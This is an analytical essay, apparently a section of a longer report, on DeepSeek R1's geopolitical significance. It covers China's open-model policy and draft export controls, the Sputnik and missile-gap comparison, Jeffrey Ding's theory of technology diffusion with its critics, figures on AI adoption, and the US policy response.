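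This is the best argument that an open model could strengthen China and hurt the United States, but it requires several further steps. Code written at that level for Nvidia's chips does not run on Huawei's, so DeepSeek could mainly pass on skill. Huawei would also have to make enough chips, and Schneider noted that it was short of the manufacturing equipment to do so. Feith estimated that Nvidia had a large lead in chip performance, which suggests that software was not Huawei's only problem. And as long as DeepSeek's innovations ran best on Nvidia hardware, its success gave people another reason to buy that hardware.

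### Would China keep its models open?

Brundage did not expect the openness to last. DeepSeek had made a long-term commitment to open source, but he thought its employees and the Chinese government would both begin to question it as AI became more capable. Schneider called this his "base case too". Chinese rules for releasing models had focused on political content, and he pointed out that a model could meet them and still help someone cut off a city's power. He doubted any government would accept that. Xu was less sure, since Chinese officials had so far been strikingly friendly to open source.

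By August 2026, as Webster noted, Chinese companies had also published the weights of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, all much stronger than R1. In July, Xi Jinping had called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

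American chip controls may have helped keep Chinese models open. Webster pointed out that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while also training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. The company gives up revenue but wins attention that helps it attract investors and staff.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gained ground overseas since R1 because they are cheap and have improved. The gain is hard to measure. Xu remarked that developers of open software usually don't know who is using it unless the users tell them. Download counts are only a rough guide, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people.

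Pressure for tighter control grew during 2026. In July, Reuters reported that officials and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned regulators that tighter rules would limit adoption of their technology abroad. On 16 October, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports.

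The draft is fairly lenient on open source, exempting technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers and simplifying licensing for other open-source exports. It does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through apps or websites. Some of the bans are strict, though. Companies could not export large models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code.

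The exemption covers R1 and every other model already published. But a new model isn't public before its first release, so that release could require permission, even if permission is easy to get. Within a week of the proposal, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another AI company, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. It could do this only for future models, since nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

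Brundage and Schneider gave no date, so their forecast could still come true, but anyone who acted on it in January 2025 would have been wrong for at least 21 months. They were more accurate about the reasons for tighter control. The commerce ministry justified its draft partly by citing the danger of AI that writes malicious software and threatens critical infrastructure, which resembles Schneider's example of the city lights.

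Webster thought it entirely possible that this kind of danger would eventually turn Beijing against open releases. Since it had not yet done so, he thought officials still found the risk acceptable, and he noted that American and British testers had rated recent Chinese models well behind the leading ones in hacking. If he is right, the real test of the forecast will come when a Chinese company has a model that can match the best American ones at hacking and has to ask whether it may publish the weights.

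## What does the history of Sputnik teach about DeepSeek?

Sputnik led Americans to think they were much further behind than they were, so the comparison with 1957 could still hold even though American models were ahead in January 2025. Jeffrey Ding draws a different lesson from the Soviet Union, which often invented things first but was slow to use them. He believes China has a similar weakness, although recent figures on AI use support this less clearly than the older ones he relied on. The American reaction to R1 in its first year was nothing like the reaction to Sputnik.

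### A short lag and an imaginary gap

The United States launched a satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. According to CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, it could have put one into orbit a year before the Soviet Union did if President Eisenhower had made it a priority. He preferred to spend the money on rockets for weapons. Both countries had announced plans to launch satellites, so Sputnik did not surprise American officials, who saw it mainly as a propaganda defeat.

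The public was more alarmed, partly because of what happened next. The Soviet Union put a dog into orbit on 3 November, and the first American attempt at a satellite blew up on the launch pad on 6 December (Lehman 2016, *“Sputnik-like” Events*). Television showed the contrast vividly. When Explorer 1 finally flew, it weighed 31 pounds, while the satellite that had carried the dog weighed 1,121. The Soviet Union had a real lead in lifting heavy loads, and Explorer 1 did not end it.

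Americans soon feared a missile gap, a large Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The numbers below come mostly from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal account of how American intelligence agencies got their estimates wrong.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready for use |
|---|---|
| Forecast, December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
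| Forecast, February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | about 50 by mid-1961 |
| Estimate of the current force, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, which was still somewhat high |

The first forecast was at least twenty times too high. The agencies had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production, and they reasoned that not finding missiles didn't prove there were none. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting of mass production. The Army and Navy gave the most accurate estimates, but few people believed them because both were competing with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a low number.

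American spy satellites settled the question of the missile gap. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Bird and Bird concluded in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably had been since 1959. The supposed Soviet lead had already been a central issue in the 1960 presidential election.

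This history weakens a common objection to Andreessen's phrase. Huw Roberts and others argued that R1 was no Sputnik because China had not overtaken the United States. But if a Sputnik moment requires the rival to be ahead in what people fear, Sputnik itself doesn't qualify. The Soviet Union led in satellites for a few months and in heavy rockets for longer, but it was not ahead in missiles ready for use, which were what people feared.

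One reason to doubt the comparison is that Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 followed OpenAI's o1. Another is that R1's abilities were much easier to check than Soviet missile strength. The belief in a missile gap lasted almost four years because outsiders couldn't count Soviet missiles, but anyone could download R1 and test it the same day. DeepSeek's stock of chips was more like the Soviet missiles, because outsiders could only guess at its size.

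### Inventing a technology and using it

Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce inventions that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through its economy. He accepts in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* that the two usually go together, because the country that invents something has a head start in using it. But a country can be better at one than the other, since adoption also depends on trade, trained workers and links between universities and companies. He cites an estimate that rich countries owe more than 90% of their productivity improvements to knowledge from abroad.

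General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can improve almost every part of an economy, but their benefits take a long time to arrive. Ding explained why in Schneider's ChinaTalk piece, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. A factory used to draw its power from one central steam engine through shafts and belts. To gain much from electricity, it had to give each machine its own electric drive and change its layout. Thousands of firms had to make changes like this, and they needed ordinary engineers to do it.

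Ding thinks countries become great powers by spreading new technologies across their economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, and Americans went there for their doctorates. But universities across the United States trained mechanical engineers, who spread the use of interchangeable parts from one industry to another. In his account, that broad base of skill mattered more than German science in determining which country became the leading economy.

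The Soviet Union is Ding's main example of a country that could invent technologies but not adopt them widely. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national income on research than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But in a comparison of several countries across nine technologies, it ranked first at pioneering them and last at adopting them throughout the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry was using technology as good, on average, as that of the United States or Western Europe. Ding blames central planning, which could concentrate effort on a mission like Sputnik but not spread computers through ordinary businesses.

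Finally, he argues that China has a milder version of the same problem. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), testimony to a congressional commission, contains most of the evidence.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on indicators of innovation, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on indicators of diffusion, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
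| World rank for access to and use of digital technology | 83rd | 16th |
| Universities able to train AI engineers, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

The first two rows are the most convincing because they compare innovation and diffusion using the same source, the Global Innovation Index. China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. The rank of 83rd is much weaker evidence about AI today because it comes from a 2017 report.

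The university figures count every university where at least one researcher has published a paper at a leading AI conference. This measures research, which is closer to innovation than to diffusion, and doesn't show how many engineers each university trains. Ding uses it because raw numbers of graduates ignore quality. In the ChinaTalk interview he gave different totals, about 100 Chinese universities and 400 American ones, so the ratio depends on how he counts, but the American lead is large either way.

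R1 was mostly further evidence that China has excellent engineers at the frontier. Ding never denied that, and if he is right, it is not what matters most. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) found similar strength in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a study of nearly 14 million Chinese patents. As China took out more patents in critical technologies, their quality did not fall relative to American ones.

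However, companies could use R1 in their work, unlike Sputnik, and that difference matters to this theory. Ding told UBS in June 2026 that the typical engineer he has in mind can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work. R1 was that kind of model, so it was both an invention and an aid to diffusion in any country with enough engineers to use it.

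### Missiles or electricity?

In 2025, Ding criticised the Cold War comparison more directly in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*. He said that talk of an AI arms race assumes AI weapons are separate objects, like missiles, so that a country with fewer of them is at a disadvantage, as in a missile gap. He expects AI to be built into many military systems and businesses instead, so he prefers to compare it to electricity.

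This is a good objection to treating model rankings like missile counts, because a lead of a few points on a benchmark doesn't measure how much a country's army or factories have gained from AI. Ding thinks the missile gap is a bad model of how AI works, but he also told ChinaTalk that the "illusory missile gap" shows how overestimating a rival can make countries more willing to escalate a conflict.

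The comparison with electricity is weakest where one group can use AI without waiting for everyone else to adopt it. A government with the best hacking model, for example, doesn't need small businesses to buy it first. Ding replied that the most important targets are not connected to the internet. He cited Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which required spies on the ground and a replica of the site. His reply is strong for the best-protected targets but much weaker for ordinary company networks, which attackers can reach online.

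The interviewer also asked about AI that improves itself until a company has the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. Ding doubted that a small lead would grow too fast for other countries to catch up. Even if such geniuses existed, he said, turning their ideas into useful products would be slow and difficult. He added that he is not a technical expert and might be wrong. His theory would matter much less if AI could also do most of the work of adoption, since a shortage of human engineers would then hold a country back less.

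### Three objections

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objected that Ding's theory explains the past but can't guide policy, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can make a reasonable guess by looking at patents. If patents for many different kinds of invention use a technology's vocabulary, the technology probably has many uses. Drezner's objection is now much weaker for AI, because people already use it in many kinds of work.

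It is harder to answer Drezner's other complaint, that few politicians will have a reason to act in time if a technology takes decades to change the balance of power. Ding replied that they can at least avoid policies that hurt their own country, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in the United States. Beyond that, he thought his job was to find the answer, which politicians would then have to apply.

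Ding argues in his book that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1980s and 1990s because it was slower to spread computers through its economy. David Kang thought a simpler explanation was that Japan had far fewer people, and he questioned whether China would fail as Japan had. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size.

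Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. By that standard, Japan came closer to the United States than China has. In the early 1990s, Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, and its output per person reached about 85% of the American level. China's economy is now about 65% of the size of America's, which implies output per person of only about 16%. But Kang's arithmetic still holds for total size. To match the American economy, China would need to raise its output per person from about 16% to 25% of the American level, which is much easier than matching American efficiency.

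The third objection is that software spreads faster than power lines. Teddy Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and the White House, raised it in Ding's ChinaTalk interview. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so a few experts at a few companies might be able to supply everyone.

Ding conceded that his expectation of several decades might be "a bit outdated" for software. To test it, he suggested measuring the time from when 1% of firms in the first industry adopt a technology until the typical industry reaches 50%. By such measures, he said, diffusion had become only slightly faster and still took decades. In the later podcast he cited a study of rich countries, which found that new technologies now reach the leading firms in other countries sooner but take longer to spread from those firms to the rest of the economy. R1 fits the first trend well, since DeepSeek matched a new American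 technique within months. Whether the second holds for AI depends on how quickly ordinary firms adopt it.

### Who uses AI more?

According to official figures reported by China Innovation Watch (2026), 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025, about two and a half times as many as a year earlier. That was 42.8% of the population, compared with 54.6% in the United States. The true difference may be smaller, because the Chinese figure includes children, while the American one appears to come from a survey of working-age adults.

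Other estimates put China much further behind. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* noted that an official Chinese figure from earlier in 2025, about 36.5%, was more than double Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft relied mainly on telemetry (usage data that software sends back to its maker), which may miss many users of Chinese apps. Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates first in the world, with 64% of working-age people using AI, which shows that personal use is a poor measure of national power.

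Ding cares more about businesses. China Innovation Watch cited an estimate that the share of Chinese industry using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. Taken literally, this would put China close to Ding's 50% mark decades ahead of schedule. So many factories are unlikely to have reorganised their work in a year, so the figure probably includes firms that had only begun to try AI. Ding told UBS that he gives almost no weight to surveys in which firms say they are "using AI". He prefers to look at job advertisements and at how much text companies pay to have models process.

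Ding still expected the United States to win what he called a diffusion marathon. China was well behind in cloud computing and in digitizing business records, and Chinese companies were less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because companies don't need a subscription to run an open model on their own computers. Overall, the data support Ding's view that the United States was ahead in late 2025, but give much less support to the idea that China is slow to adopt AI, at least for personal use.

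### What Washington did next

The best-known American response to Sputnik in education was the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, which became law on 2 September 1958, eleven months after the launch. The act authorised $295 million over four years for student loans alone. A student could borrow up to $1,000 a year at 3% interest, and the government would cancel up to half the debt of anyone who later taught in a public school. Colleges had to give special consideration to future teachers and to students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or modern languages. The act also paid for school science equipment, graduate fellowships, language centres and vocational training. It cost about $1 billion in total, or roughly $11 billion at today's prices.

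Most of these ideas predated Sputnik. The Senate had passed education funding bills in each of the previous three Congresses, but all of them died in the House, according to a Senate history that STS Infrastructures quotes. After the launch, committee clerk Stewart McClure suggested presenting such a bill as a defence measure, and its sponsors put "defense" in the title, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Eisenhower thought education advocates and scientists were exploiting the panic, and complained that "one had only to say 'moon' or 'missile' and everyone went berserk."

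The panic also had a more dangerous effect, as fear of Soviet missiles helped to drive a nuclear build-up. People who hope for another Sputnik moment are usually thinking of the scholarships instead. Lehman counted 5,543 American nuclear weapons in 1957 and 31,255 ten years later, though Sputnik was not the only cause of the increase.

After R1, Washington first tightened and then loosened its limits on selling chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from freely selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 export rules, but it allowed sales again that summer. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Allowing these sales would be odd if R1 had convinced the government that it was in a race for compute.

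Policy on open models changed more clearly. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to encourage American open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards. Rampell had wanted something similar. The plan also proposed places where companies could test AI tools, the sort of help with adoption that Ding recommends.

On research and education, the government did nearly the opposite of what it had done in 1958. The administration created a task force on AI education in April 2025, but it also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress refused to cut that much. Eleven months after R1's release, Congress had passed no law for AI comparable to the NDEA.

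Judged by the reaction it caused, R1 was at most a minor Sputnik moment in its first year. It frightened investors, gave politicians a slogan and probably strengthened the case for American open models. Stargate, the largest investment plan of that period, can't have been a response to the panic because it was announced before the crash. American companies were already spending heavily on AI, so R1 had less room to prompt new effort than Sputnik did. R1 also didn't carry the threat of nuclear attack, which had made even student loans seem urgent after Sputnik.

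In June 2026, Ding's biggest worry was that the United States was restricting foreign students while reducing its support for universities and community colleges. He attributed the country's earlier win over Japan in computing partly to its ability to recruit software engineers from all over the world. He thought the United States still had more room for mistakes than China because it had started so far ahead in its ability to put AI to use.
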